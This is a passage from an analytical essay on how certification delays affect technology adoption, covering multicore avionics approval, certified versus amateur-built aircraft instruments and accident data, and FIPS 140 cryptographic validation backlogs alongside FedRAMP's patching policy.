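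An earlier approval does not automatically carry over to the next aircraft. Each customer has to write a change impact analysis, which sets out what has changed and which evidence still holds. Software can lose credit even if its code has not changed, because Reeve's list of possible changes includes new regulations, a hotter or more exposed location, a higher assurance level, different connections and new development tools.

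Suppose the maintenance recorder's supplier adds 2,000 lines of code to log engine vibration. The analysis shows that the recorder is still at level D, fits within its memory and its 5 ms, and sends nothing new to other partitions. The supplier therefore tests the change at level D, which takes 31 to 80 person-days at the Eurocontrol rates. The integrator checks that the complete set still works within its limits. The existing evidence for the flight display and flight management software remains valid. Without partitions, the new lines would need level A evidence, which would take 167 to 667 person-days, and the display's supplier would also have to show that they could not disturb the display. Some of this difference again arises because the level A rate comes from harder programs.

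If the new recorder needed 7 ms, the integrator could take 2 ms from the spare time and verify the new timetable. If there were no spare time and the display had to give up 2 ms, the display's supplier would have to repeat its timing analysis at level A. If pilots began shutting down engines based on the vibration readings, a wrong reading could endanger the aircraft, and the level D evidence would no longer be enough.

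It is unclear how much money this saves in practice. Radack and colleagues expect "dramatically" lower costs but give no figures, and their companies sell the products. Hilderman's rule of thumb suggests that credit works best for whole partitions left unchanged. In his experience, developers do better to rewrite a component if less than 80% of it can stay the same, and he expects only that most modules written under DO-178C will be at least 70% reusable.

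### How cores interfere with each other

The timetable works because only one program runs at a time. A multicore processor has two or more cores that run programs at the same time but share the connections to memory and often a cache, a small store of recently used data.

Suppose the flight display needs 16 of its 20 ms when it runs alone, but this time the maintenance recorder is copying a large file on another core while the display runs. The two programs' memory requests have to queue, and the copying pushes the display's data out of the shared cache, so the processor has to fetch it again. The display now needs 24 ms and misses its deadline, even though the recorder never touched its memory or its place in the timetable. The partition still guarantees 20 ms of processor time, but it no longer guarantees how much work the display can finish in that time.

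Engineers call such a route an interference channel. Finding them all is hard because chip makers design for high average speed and keep much of the internal design secret. Radack and colleagues say that without the maker's information it may be impossible to fully understand the chip's behaviour. Collins therefore ran tests that produced more interference than normal operation would, and measured how much each program slowed down. *Experiences of Civil Certification of Multi-Core Processing Systems* (Tiedeman and Parkinson, 2019) describes how the integrator uses such data from the application developers to define a restricted environment, and then verifies the programs' worst-case running times in it. Another approach is to limit how much each program can use the shared parts of the chip. The operating system maker Green Hills Software says it spent 80 staff-years on multicore partitioning.

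Interference can also prevent a company from earning certification credit one application at a time. Under the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), a company that has shown robust partitioning across the cores can verify each application separately. Otherwise, if interference can affect an application, the company has to test it with all the software running in its final configuration. Adding a maintenance recorder to a computer without proven partitioning could therefore force the display's supplier to repeat level A tests.

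Developers can reuse some of their single-core certification evidence when they move software to a multicore processor. In *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, Ruiz describes a software library of about 11,000 lines whose multicore version differs from the certified single-core version in only 15 places. Its maker, AdaCore, can reuse much of the coverage evidence, but cannot simply reuse timing results that assumed each program ran without competition from other programs.

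### From the first multicore chip to level A

IBM's POWER4, usually considered the first commercial multicore processor, went on sale in 2001, and dual-core chips reached desktop computers in 2005. Avionics suppliers began to adopt multicore chips only in the early 2010s, according to Ruiz, and at the time neither they nor the authorities had a consistent way to deal with interference.

DO-178C did not help, because it was written for programs that run one after another on a single core. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of specialists from authorities on several continents, pointed this out in *Multi-core Processors* (2016), better known as CAST-32A. The paper set objectives for identifying interference channels and showing that programs still meet their deadlines. Every page carried a notice that the paper was not official policy.

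Meanwhile, EASA dealt with multicore projects through a generic review document. In February 2020, Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reported that joint guidance was due within months. EASA published its part, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), two years later, and the FAA's circular followed in January 2024. Rapita Systems, a company that tests multicore avionics, considers the two documents technically equivalent.

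The first level A approval came before either document, in March 2021, when Canada's aviation authority approved the PU-3000, a computer that CMC Electronics had built to replace the flight director on an older jet. CMC had begun to explore multicore designs in 2012, according to Aviation Today's *PU-3000 Achieves Multicore Processor Industry First* (2021). It started cautiously, running only the operating system and some of its own supporting software across several cores, partly to gain experience and to familiarise the authorities with the technology. Green Hills Software's *CMC Electronics* reports that the FAA and EASA accepted the Canadian approval. In September 2024, Collins received what it calls the first FAA approval for a processor with all cores in use at once for software of every level. Collins estimates that this provides 75% more capability than a single-core processor, according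 to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval* (2024).

Twenty years passed between POWER4 and the PU-3000. This matches the estimate of about two decades that Sam Thompson, an engineer at Rapita Systems, gives in Aerospace Innovations' *The March To Multicore Processors Continues* (2026).

Certification took up less than half of that time. For roughly the first ten years, avionics suppliers seem to have had little interest in multicore chips, since single-core chips were still on sale and met their needs. For about the next four years, suppliers wanted to use multicore chips but had no agreed method of showing that they were safe. CMC received its approval four years and four months after CAST-32A appeared, so meeting the paper's final text cannot have taken longer than that. There is no public information on how much of this period came after CMC finished the computer.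 Even if the authorities had approved the PU-3000 on the day CMC finished it, the lag would have been at least 15 years.

CMC's approval also shows that a company can succeed without official guidance if the authorities agree on what they want to see. But official guidance does not remove all uncertainty. The European and US documents list what a company has to show but don't prescribe a method. Jay Thomas of the toolmaker TASKING told Aerospace Innovations that some programmes had spent years studying interference without reaching a design they could certify. Thompson adds that authorities still differ on which methods they accept. The FAA's circular does not cover simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run several programs at once, because neither industry nor the authorities know enough about it yet.

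### What the wait cost

Most multicore chips in aircraft still run only one core, according to Thompson. With the other cores switched off, the chip behaves like an old single-core processor, and the manufacturer avoids the multicore process, which Thompson calls expensive and time-consuming. He gives no count, and his company sells help with that process, but his explanation is plausible. Single-core chips are disappearing from the market, so manufacturers have to buy multicore chips even when they need only one core.

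Companies can switch on the other cores later, sometimes without recompiling the applications. But even if the engineering is easy by then, CAST-32A calls for a new set of documents as evidence when a company puts software on a core that it had switched off.

Airlines seem to have lost relatively little so far. A specialist at Wind River told Aerospace Innovations that many avionics functions still work well on one core, although advanced flight control and autonomy need more. The main drawbacks were probably extra weight and power consumption, and less room for new functions.

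Airlines could not install uncertified multicore computers, although owners of small aircraft, who fly under lighter rules, have more choice. Displacement therefore took an unusual form, in which airliner manufacturers looked for designs that needed less evidence. Switching off cores is a harmless example because it sacrifices only performance. An earlier example was more worrying. Hilderman recalls that when DO-178 covered software but no comparable standard covered electronic hardware, companies moved functions into custom chips to avoid software certification. RTCA closed this gap in 2000 with a hardware standard, DO-254.

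These costs have to be weighed against the safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software. This is impressive given how much airliners depend on software, but DO-178C does not account for all of it. A level A system has to be a hundred times as reliable as a level B system, and according to Hilderman, most of that improvement has to come from redundant hardware. There is also no fleet of airliners with uncertified software for comparison. Hilderman claims that products developed under the standard have 80% to 90% fewer returns, which would be evidence that it works, but he does not explain how this was measured. The safety record also comes almost entirely from single-core computers. Multicore systems at level A have not been in service long enough to add much to it.

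Still, some of the delay was probably justified. Verifying one core at a time can miss interference between cores, so if the authorities had approved multicore computers in 2005 with existing methods, they could have let a flight control program into service that was occasionally too slow. The first ten years of the delay are much harder to justify, because hardly anyone in avionics seems to have been working on a better method. Starting that work earlier could have shortened the delay without lowering the standard of evidence.

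## Certified and uncertified instruments in small aircraft

Small private aircraft in the United States provide something close to a natural experiment on certification. A factory-built plane generally needs instruments that the FAA has approved, but amateurs who build their own planes may install unapproved instruments and fly in the same airspace. Manufacturers sometimes sell the same instrument for both kinds of plane, so the price difference gives a rough idea of what certification costs.

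The comparison is less useful for safety, because the planes also differ. The manufacturer of a factory-built plane has to show that the design complies with Part 23 of the federal aviation rules, which covers planes with up to 19 passenger seats. For an amateur-built plane, the FAA only reviews documents and inspects the finished aircraft once. The builder then tests it over sparsely populated land, without passengers, before normal use. *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a National Transportation Safety Board study, reports that nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft were on the US register by 2012, almost a tenth of the general aviation fleet, which consists mostly of private aircraft.

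### What certification added to the price

A wing stalls, abruptly losing lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Pilots usually judge this angle from their airspeed, but the safe speed depends on the plane's weight and how tightly it is turning. An angle-of-attack indicator shows directly how close the wing is to stalling. It could help prevent loss of control in flight, the leading cause of fatal accidents in general aviation according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025).

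One such indicator cost $500 to $600 for an amateur-built plane, but $5,000 to $6,000 to install in a certified one. Greg Bowles of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association gave these figures in *Updating The Rules* (Baldwin, 2013) and called the difference "purely a bureaucratic cost". Bowles also chaired the committee that advised the FAA on rewriting Part 23.

The gap was once smaller. AVweb's *Angle of Attack*, a buyer's guide published before the FAA relaxed its policy, lists kits for $400 to $1,490. Two makers had FAA letters confirming that a mechanic could fit their kits to a certified plane as a minor alteration. One of them, Alpha Systems, charged $700 to $1,300 for most kits and estimated that more than 3,000 of its systems were flying, about 40% of them in certified aircraft.

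Kits that sensed the position of the wing flaps were much harder to get approved. Alpha's kit avoided this problem by ignoring the flaps, so it read incorrectly when they were extended. Some owners of certified planes installed the flap-sensing kits anyway, but the kits' maker could not tell AVweb how many because "customers try and keep it quiet". Bowles's tenfold gap therefore applies only to some devices. EAA's *FAA Releases Relaxed AoA Policy for GA Aircraft* (2014), from the association of amateur builders, attributes low sales among owners of certified planes to cost and hassle. But even the cheap, legal kits were rare, which suggests that many pilots did not want one.

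Bill Stone, a manager at the large avionics maker Garmin, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) for its article *Cheaper, safer, better* that a product might cost a couple of million dollars to develop under standards written by ASTM International's industry committees. Full FAA approval might raise this to $8 million or $10 million for planes under 6,000 pounds, and to $20 million for all Part 23 planes. AOPA attributes much of the increase to the same line-by-line software verification that airliners need.

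These costs matter most in a small market. If Garmin sold 2,000 units (an invented figure), it would have to recover $1,000 per unit under the lighter standard and $4,000 to $10,000 under full approval. If it sold 20,000, it would have to recover only $400 to $1,000 per unit under full approval.

Stone said the extra money bought no perceptible difference in performance. That may well be true, but certification is mostly about rare failures, which a buyer comparing two displays would not notice. Bowles, Stone and AOPA all wanted lighter rules, and none of them published accounts to support the figures.

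Garmin first sold its G5, a small electronic display of the plane's attitude, speed and altitude, for less than $2,000 to owners of amateur-built planes. According to AOPA, owners of certified planes would have paid tens of thousands of dollars for something similar. After the FAA accepted a less demanding form of approval, Garmin offered them a certified G5 for a little over $2,000. So the approval process probably accounted for most of the earlier price difference.

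### Handheld GPS and crashes into terrain

Many owners of certified planes did without the new instruments. Others carried uncertified handheld devices, which was legal because they did not install them. Baldwin describes cockpits with wires strung across them and suction cups on the windows. One flight instructor knew pilots who failed their instrument flying tests because they were busy with equipment on their laps.

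Bowles argued that this form of displacement had saved lives. Until about 2007, flying a controllable plane into the ground or an obstacle was roughly the second most common cause of fatal accidents in general aviation. By 2012 it had dropped out of the top ten, according to Bowles, who credited handheld GPS.

Official rankings do not support such a large fall. These crashes ranked second for 2001 to 2015 in FAA data reported by Wood (2019) in *Top 10 causes of fatal GA accidents*, third for 2000 to 2018 in a joint review with the NTSB that the FAA (2021) sent to Congress, and fourth for 2014 to 2023 in the FAA's fact sheet. Each ranking covers many years, so Bowles may have been right about 2012 alone, but one good year is weak evidence that a technology works.

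The number of fatal crashes into terrain fell by about half between 2008 and 2017. Wood partly credits safety campaigns and the GAJSC, a joint committee of the FAA and industry. The committee had been promoting training and encouraging owners to install GPS and terrain warning systems since 2000, according to GAJSC's *The Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT) Working Group Report is Available Now!*. Handheld GPS is one of several possible causes of the decline.

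Kenny, a statistician at AOPA's safety institute, provides a more direct test in *Accident Analysis*, which compares 1995–2004 with 2005–2014, the decade in which pilots took up portable electronics. In cloud or poor visibility, accidents of all kinds fell by 42%, but crashes into terrain fell by only 20%, so their share of accidents rose from 10% to 14%. On clear nights, crashes into terrain fell by 16%, while all accidents fell by 35%.

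If handheld GPS had been as effective as Bowles thought, crashes into terrain should have fallen faster than other accidents. Kenny suspects that pilots used the extra information to fly in worse conditions instead of keeping a larger safety margin. The accident data cannot confirm this, because they do not show who was carrying a device, and the decline might have been even slower without the devices. Still, Kenny's comparison is much better evidence than Bowles's ranking. It gives no reason to think that displacement made these pilots safer, but it also does not show that the devices caused accidents.

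### How the FAA relaxed its approvals

In February 2014 the FAA introduced a simpler approval procedure for angle-of-attack indicators, set out in *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014). The manufacturer describes the device and certifies that it meets an ASTM standard and that the company has a suitable quality system. The FAA can approve the device based on that statement, without auditing the factory.

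In return, the manufacturer must accept strict limits on the device. It may draw electrical power from the plane but must not connect to any certified system, such as the stall warning. Its failure must not endanger the aircraft. A label must state that the device is not a primary flight instrument, and pilots may not rely on it to justify a slower approach or a shorter landing. A mechanic still has to decide whether the device suits the particular plane.

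This simple kind of partitioning lets the FAA ask for much less evidence about the indicator. Even with separate wiring, a wrong reading can still mislead the pilot, so the manufacturer's instructions must include a test that the readings do not conflict with the certified stall warning.

Manufacturers responded quickly, and four new systems appeared at an air show that July, according to GAJSC's *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017). AIN's *Garmin AOA Easy to Install, Reasonably Priced* (2015) reports that Garmin was selling one for $1,499 by November 2015. That price was far below Bowles's figure, which included installation, but no cheaper than Alpha's older kits. The policy seems to have done more to widen the choice and attract a major manufacturer than to lower the minimum price.

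It is unclear how many owners bought an indicator, and the GAJSC was still trying to collect installation numbers in 2017. The GAJSC also describes two studies of how the indicators affected flying, neither of which measured accidents. At the University of North Dakota, pilots with an indicator lowered the nose about 0.7 degrees more in the turn before landing, when a stall is especially dangerous. A group of universities found steadier approaches in some situations but no improvement after a simulated engine failure. At one of these universities, pilots who used the display without training flew less steady approaches than the others.

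In 2016 the FAA extended the idea to other optional equipment whose failure would have only minor effects, according to Flying's *New FAA Policy Encourages the Use of Safety Equipment*. Examples include traffic alerts, terrain warnings and some autopilots.

Approving the G5 was a bolder step, because a pilot in cloud depends on an attitude display to keep the wings level. Stone told AOPA that Garmin tests the finished unit against its specification, and that a simple device does not need its internals examined. The FAA had approved mechanical instruments in much the same way before instruments contained software. Such testing is more convincing for a simple display than for a complex system with many possible states.

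The FAA also began to give more weight to the stakes. Previously, an attitude indicator for a small Cessna had to meet the same standard as an electronic flight display for a Boeing 737. Cessna owners often had decades-old mechanical gyroscopes instead, and pilots routinely practised for their failure. A new display with weaker evidence behind it could easily be safer than the gyroscope it replaced.

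### The rewrite of Part 23

The old version of Part 23 sorted planes mainly by weight and propulsion and prescribed many details of their design. If a new technology did not fit, the FAA had to write special conditions for it, which could take years. The rewritten rule states the safety performance a plane must achieve, and manufacturers can comply by following industry standards accepted by the FAA.

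The rewrite was slow. The FAA began to study the problem in 2008 and set up its advisory committee in 2011. Congress ordered a new rule in 2013, the FAA published it in 2016, and it took effect in August 2017.

Bowles's committee had hoped to double safety and halve the cost of certification. The FAA (2016) predicted much smaller gains in the final rule, with $17.9 million in safety benefits and $9.9 million in cost savings, against $3.9 million in costs. By Stone's figures, full approval of one product for all Part 23 planes would add about $18 million in costs, nearly twice the cost savings the FAA expected from the whole rewrite of Part 23.

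AOPA argues that the rewrite had "virtually nothing to do" with the cheaper instruments. It credits a new engineering standard and a change of attitude among the FAA's leaders, who reinterpreted the existing rules. The timing supports this, since the 2014 and 2016 policies both came before the new rule took effect. But the two efforts were not entirely separate, because the Part 23 committee had worked with the GAJSC to promote better stall awareness in small planes, and that work led to the 2014 policy.

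Internal policy is also less secure than a regulation. The 2014 memo was due to expire after three years unless the FAA renewed it. AOPA also admits that most approvals of the newer instruments were case by case, which makes it hard for a company to plan an investment. The rewrite gave the FAA a firmer legal basis for approving the production of low-risk equipment, though it may matter more for new aircraft designs than for instruments in old aircraft.

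Amateur builders still get some products first. Kitplanes' *2026 Avionics and Lights Buyer's Guide* notes that manufacturers test products in the amateur-built market before they seek certification. It lists an uncertified instrument that combines attitude, airspeed, altitude and angle of attack for about $1,495. Owners of certified planes may have to wait for such products, but other pilots have often found some of the faults by the time they arrive.

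### Glass cockpits and fatal accidents

If owners of certified planes were less safe because they had to wait for newer instruments, planes with those instruments should have had fewer serious accidents. In 2010 the NTSB tested this for glass cockpits, which show flight information on electronic screens instead of separate dials. It compared 8,364 small planes built between 2002 and 2006, when manufacturers were changing from dials to screens. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* summarises the study, and further figures come from Plane & Pilot and Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

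| | Glass cockpit | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Planes | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Average trip | 96 miles | 25 miles |

The overall accident rates were almost the same. Trescott gives 3.77 for glass cockpits and 3.71 for dials, while Plane & Pilot gives the reverse. But the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with glass cockpits. The NTSB cautioned that the fatal rates were based on small numbers. The planes with dials also did more instructional flying, often close to an airport, while those with glass cockpits made longer personal and business trips, with more exposure to bad weather and high ground. When a board member asked whether the aircraft or the mission explained the difference, a staff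 member could not say for sure.

The NTSB study separated flights by purpose, so AOPA's *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions* goes too far in objecting that the study did not take the type of mission into account. Instructional flights had equally low fatal rates in both groups, but glass cockpits had the higher rate in personal and business flying. However, that category is broad enough to include both a short flight on a clear afternoon and a long trip through cloud.

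Trescott, who teaches pilots to use glass cockpits, estimates that personal and business flying across the whole fleet had 1.70 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2007, compared with 1.03 for planes with glass cockpits. But the glass cockpit planes were nearly new, while the whole fleet includes planes more than 80 years old.

The type of flight may also depend partly on the instruments. If a pilot sets off in weather that would have made them cancel the trip without a better display, correcting for the type of flight hides some of the harm. Kenny suspects the same behaviour with handheld devices. Collisions with terrain made up 16% of the accidents with glass cockpits and 8% of those with dials, although better navigation displays should have helped to prevent them.

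Glass cockpits can also fail in unfamiliar ways. In one accident, a blocked air pressure tube caused the electronic display to lose its airspeed, altitude and rate of climb readings, and the only message to the pilot was that the air data computer had failed. In a conventional cockpit, the same blockage would have disabled only the airspeed indicator.

All the planes in this study were factory-built under certified designs, so it cannot show whether uncertified instruments are more dangerous. It weakens the assumption that getting newer instruments later leads to more deaths. A later AOPA study of about 20,000 certified planes also found no reduction in accident rates with newer instruments, according to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*. The largest differences in that study were between classes of aircraft, according to AOPA's summary. Newer instruments may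 still help pilots who have the right training and don't take extra risks, but these studies could not examine those pilots separately.

### Accidents in amateur-built aircraft

The NTSB's 2012 study examined amateur-built aircraft, which are allowed to carry uncertified instruments. These aircraft flew about 4% of general aviation hours, but in 2011 they had 15% of all accidents and 21% of the fatal ones. Over the previous decade, their fatal accident rate per hour was about four times that of comparable aircraft.

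Instruments probably don't explain much of this. The most common events were engine failures and loss of control. Many accidents happened early in a plane's life or soon after a new owner bought it, and 14 of the 224 accidents in 2011 happened on a new owner's first flight. The pilots had at least as much total experience as other private pilots, but much less in the type of plane they were flying.

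About 35% of the owner-built planes that had accidents in 2011 had glass cockpits. The NTSB does not give the share for all owner-built planes in service, so we can't tell whether glass cockpits raised or lowered the risk of an accident. Its main recommendations concern fuel system tests, flight testing and pilot training. It even encourages builders to use the data their electronic displays record during test flights.

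The fatal accident rate appears to have fallen since the reforms. The FAA's fact sheet gives 0.83 fatal general aviation accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal year 2017 and an estimated 0.68 in 2024. General Aviation News' *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.52 for the current year as of late August 2026. GAJSC's *Partnering for GA Safety* partly credits angle-of-attack indicators, along with training and better practices among owners, but does not test their effects separately.

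The reforms made cheaper instruments available mainly to owners of certified planes. Yet the FAA reports particular improvement in 2024 among amateur-built and other experimental aircraft, along with helicopters. Amateur-built planes accounted for more than half of a 19% fall in the fatal accident rate for private planes in 2013, before any of these reforms, according to Flying's *AOPA Nall Report Shows Decline in GA Fatal Accident Rate*. Owners of amateur-built planes could already buy uncertified instruments, so the reforms can explain little of those planes' improvement.

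## Validated cryptography and security patches

While owners of certified planes waited for new instruments, they could keep flying with old ones that still worked. Waiting can be more dangerous with encryption software, because the certified version may have a published security flaw while the version that fixes it is not yet certified. US government agencies have faced this problem for years.

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that carries out encryption, digital signing and key generation inside a defined boundary. It may be a code library, part of a phone's processor, or a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. The US and Canadian governments have run a joint programme since 1995 to validate modules against the US standard FIPS 140. US agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption to protect sensitive information. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation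 Program* treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext.

### From release to certificate

The tester first checks the module's algorithms by running test inputs and comparing the results with known answers. An accredited laboratory then reads the module's documents, inspects its source code and runs the module. Among other things, the module must test itself at start-up and be able to erase its keys. The current edition, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels and 11 areas of requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). The laboratory sends its report to the joint programme, whose reviewers return comments until they are satisfied. A certificate normally lasts five years.

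OpenSSL is an open-source encryption library that many other programs rely on. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025 with post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Lightship Security, a testing laboratory, tested the library's cryptographic module and submitted version 3.5.4 for government validation. OpenSSL (2025) announced in October that only the government's review remained. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, dates the certificate to November 2026, about 13 months after that announcement and 19 months after the release.

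The certificate covers version 3.5.9 rather than 3.5.4, possibly because OpenSSL had fixed two flaws inside the module in the meantime. So the certified code was less than a year old, although its main new feature had been available for 19 months. Before this certificate, the newest module on OpenSSL's own certificates dated from 2023.

Outside government, browsers were already using post-quantum algorithms to exchange keys. By December 2026, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms. Some customers will wait even longer, because a product with an older copy of OpenSSL built into it needs a new build from its manufacturer.

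### When someone finds a flaw

In 2023 OpenSSL fixed a minor flaw in its validated module that could disrupt programs on some ARM processors. The module's certificate did not yet cover the fixed version, 3.0.9. Until it did, an agency could either keep the flawed version or install the fixed one, which NIST regarded as providing no protection. OpenSSL submitted the new version for validation and announced in January 2024 that the certificate covered it (OpenSSL, 2024).

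The next fix took much longer to be certified. In May 2024 OpenSSL disclosed that checking an oversized public key could take a very long time, which an attacker might use to tie up a program. Ten months later the government certified version 3.1.2, which had this flaw. *CGA-fp72-jrwf-7279*, a security advisory from the software supplier Chainguard, reports that no certified build contained the fix and that a fixed version was waiting for certification. OpenSSL's own certificates did not cover a fixed version until November 2026, two and a half years after the disclosure.

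This delay probably did little harm, because programs can reject oversized keys before passing them to the module. The programme's manual also provides a separate procedure for publicly reported vulnerabilities. But in August 2026 the certificate for 3.1.2 still did not cover any later version.

### How a small module limits revalidation

OpenSSL keeps its validated module small by limiting it to the cryptographic algorithms. The rest of the library handles tasks such as network protocols and file formats. The 3.1.2 module works with every library version from 3.0 to 3.5 (OpenSSL, 2025), so users can update the rest of the library without changing the validated code.

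OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 87 vulnerabilities found since version 3.0.0. Nine affected the FIPS module and one other might have. Users could fix the remaining 77, almost 90% of the total, without losing their validation. A few of those count as outside the module only because nobody had validated the affected version or processor type.

This partitioning is weaker than the kind used in airliners, because OpenSSL's module shares memory with the program that uses it. A flaw elsewhere in the library can still expose keys. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in OpenSSL's network code, outside the validated module, and it exposed keys this way. Validating only a small module saves so much work partly because it leaves out most of the code where flaws turn up.

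Other vendors draw the boundary more widely. NIST's list of modules under review includes the entire firmware of some firewalls. A fix to almost any part of that firmware produces an unvalidated version.

### The queue

NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in September 2020, days before it accepted the first modules under FIPS 140-3. In July 2026 FedRAMP, which reviews the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules in government review and 234 in laboratory testing. Only 614 had a full FIPS 140-3 certificate. By the end of November, NIST listed 181 modules in review and, on a separate list, 226 in testing.

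Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, gives an average of 542 days for the government's part of validation, up from 367 under FIPS 140-2. That is a rise of 48%, not 42% as Gervis calculates. Gervis runs SafeLogic, which sells a quicker route to a certificate, and attributes the figures to the validation programme without citing a document.

Judging roughly from other records, an average wait of 542 days is plausible for 2025, when the queue had begun to shrink, but looks too high for late 2026. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, from the consultancy Corsec, reports monthly averages from a project that monitored the government's waiting times. Between October and May, apparently of 2023–24, they ranged from 388 to 402 days for FIPS 140-2 and from 620 to 728 days for FIPS 140-3. OpenSSL waited about 400 days, and two hardware modules waited less time.

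The site sec-certs archives NIST's lists. The table combines the site's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module with its entry for an Intel module.

| Stage | Amazon module | Intel module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 329 days | 250 days |
| Review | 25 days | 50 days |
| Laboratory answers comments | 9 days | 40 days |
| Government considers the answers | 14 days | 1 day |
| Total | 377 days | 341 days |

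If reviewers had started immediately, Amazon's module could have received its certificate in about seven weeks. Most of the government's share of the certification time was therefore due to staffing and scheduling, and more reviewers could have shortened it without weakening the standard.

The wait for a reviewer had almost disappeared by 30 November 2026. Only 13 of the 172 modules named on NIST's list were waiting for a review to begin, and nine had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. Laboratories had to answer comments on about 50 others. However, some modules had been under review since the summer.

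Lawlor (2025), in a talk to OpenSSL developers and users, estimated that a typical level 1 validation takes about a year in total, with only two to four months of testing. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, which covers hardware for storing keys, gives 18 to 30 months for the whole process and a cost that can easily exceed $200,000.

NIST accepts that the process is too slow. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) write that validation times are "often incompatible with industry requirements". They describe a prototype that collects test evidence in a standard format and can award a certificate once the submission is complete. The status report, published in March 2026, covers progress up to September 2024.

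### Interim certificates and the end of FIPS 140-2

By spring 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3. The programme offered interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. According to Corsec, these certificates are valid for two years, which vendors can extend to five by submitting an update. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, a notice from the test laboratory atsec, says the certificates carry "reduced assurance" because reviewers examined the modules less rigorously. NIST credits the scheme with greatly speeding up its work. The queue therefore improved partly because reviewers checked less, at least until vendors submitted their updates.

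On 21 September 2026, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies could keep using modules with these certificates in existing systems but were no longer supposed to choose them for new ones. Many replacements were not ready. At the end of November, NIST still listed cryptographic libraries for two versions of Windows 11 as in laboratory testing, where they had been since April 2025. Apple's modules for version 26 of its operating systems were in government review, and those for version 27 were already in laboratory testing.

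FedRAMP gave cloud providers in this position three options and told them it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". They could switch to another certified module, stay on the historical one, or move to the new one before it was certified. Providers that chose either of the last two had to track the choice as an open vulnerability.

### FedRAMP puts patches first

FedRAMP had already taken a clearer position on security flaws in *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024), which cites federal figures on vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Attackers were using 42% of them on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. A provider that waits a year for a validated fix will be far too late in such cases.

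These figures cover all kinds of software, though, and cryptographic modules may do better. OpenSSL's users could fix Heartbleed, one of FedRAMP's examples, without replacing the validated module. The argument is stronger for products with wide boundaries, such as the firewalls.

Under the policy FedRAMP (2025) adopted in January 2025, a patched but unvalidated module is generally preferable to a validated one with known vulnerabilities. A provider may still keep the validated module if, for example, other measures already contain the flaw. It must choose as its default either an "update stream", which delivers the latest patches whether or not they have been validated, or a "validated module stream", which delivers only validated versions. A provider that relies on update streams must keep evidence that each major new version goes to the validation programme within six months of release.

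Update streams give vendors more generous incremental credit than avionics suppliers get, because the earlier validation temporarily supports the changed code and the new evidence comes later. FedRAMP justifies this on the grounds that many updates don't change the tested cryptographic functions. When an update does change them, FedRAMP strongly prefers algorithms that have passed the programme's tests. Vendors can automate these tests and repeat them for every release.

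FedRAMP also wanted to avoid discouraging encryption. The validation requirement applies only where data is encrypted, so a provider that cannot get a validated module might leave data unencrypted. That would be much worse than using a good module without a certificate.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) relaxes the rules further. Providers must document which modules they use, but only services in the highest class must use validated modules or their update streams. For lower classes, this is recommended or optional. Because update streams are allowed, even a provider in the highest class can install a security fix immediately.

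In October 2026 FedRAMP clarified that update streams do not cover new algorithms. A provider with an older validated OpenSSL module could have used an update stream to get the fixes in version 3.5, but could not have relied on the new version's post-quantum algorithms until the certificate arrived in November. The capability lag has largely disappeared for fixes but remains for new functions.

### What validation still catches

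How much this relaxation weakens security depends on how many defects validation would have caught. The algorithm tests can catch wrong results, and the laboratory may notice a module that fails to erase its keys, but there seems to be no recent public count of defects found this way. GAO found the same lack of data when it audited Common Criteria evaluations.

808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a critical account from a security blog, credits the programme with driving out a generation of fraudulent encryption products but also lists serious flaws in validated modules. In one YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, the self-tests that FIPS requires caused the flaw, so the certified model was weaker than the consumer one.

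An unnamed sales engineer at one vendor told the blog that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-capable key storage devices switch FIPS mode off. The figure is second-hand and comes from a single source, but if it is roughly right, many buyers pay for a certification that doesn't cover the way they run the device.

Validation is probably most useful the first time, when a laboratory examines a module that no outsider has tested. The laboratory has much less to find in a small repair to a module that has already passed, and an agency that waits for the result stays exposed to a published flaw. FedRAMP's policy reflects this difference fairly well. Its main weakness is that the six-month rule covers only major versions, so many small changes could add up to a substantially different module before a laboratory examines it again.

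## The seL4 kernel and machine-checked proof

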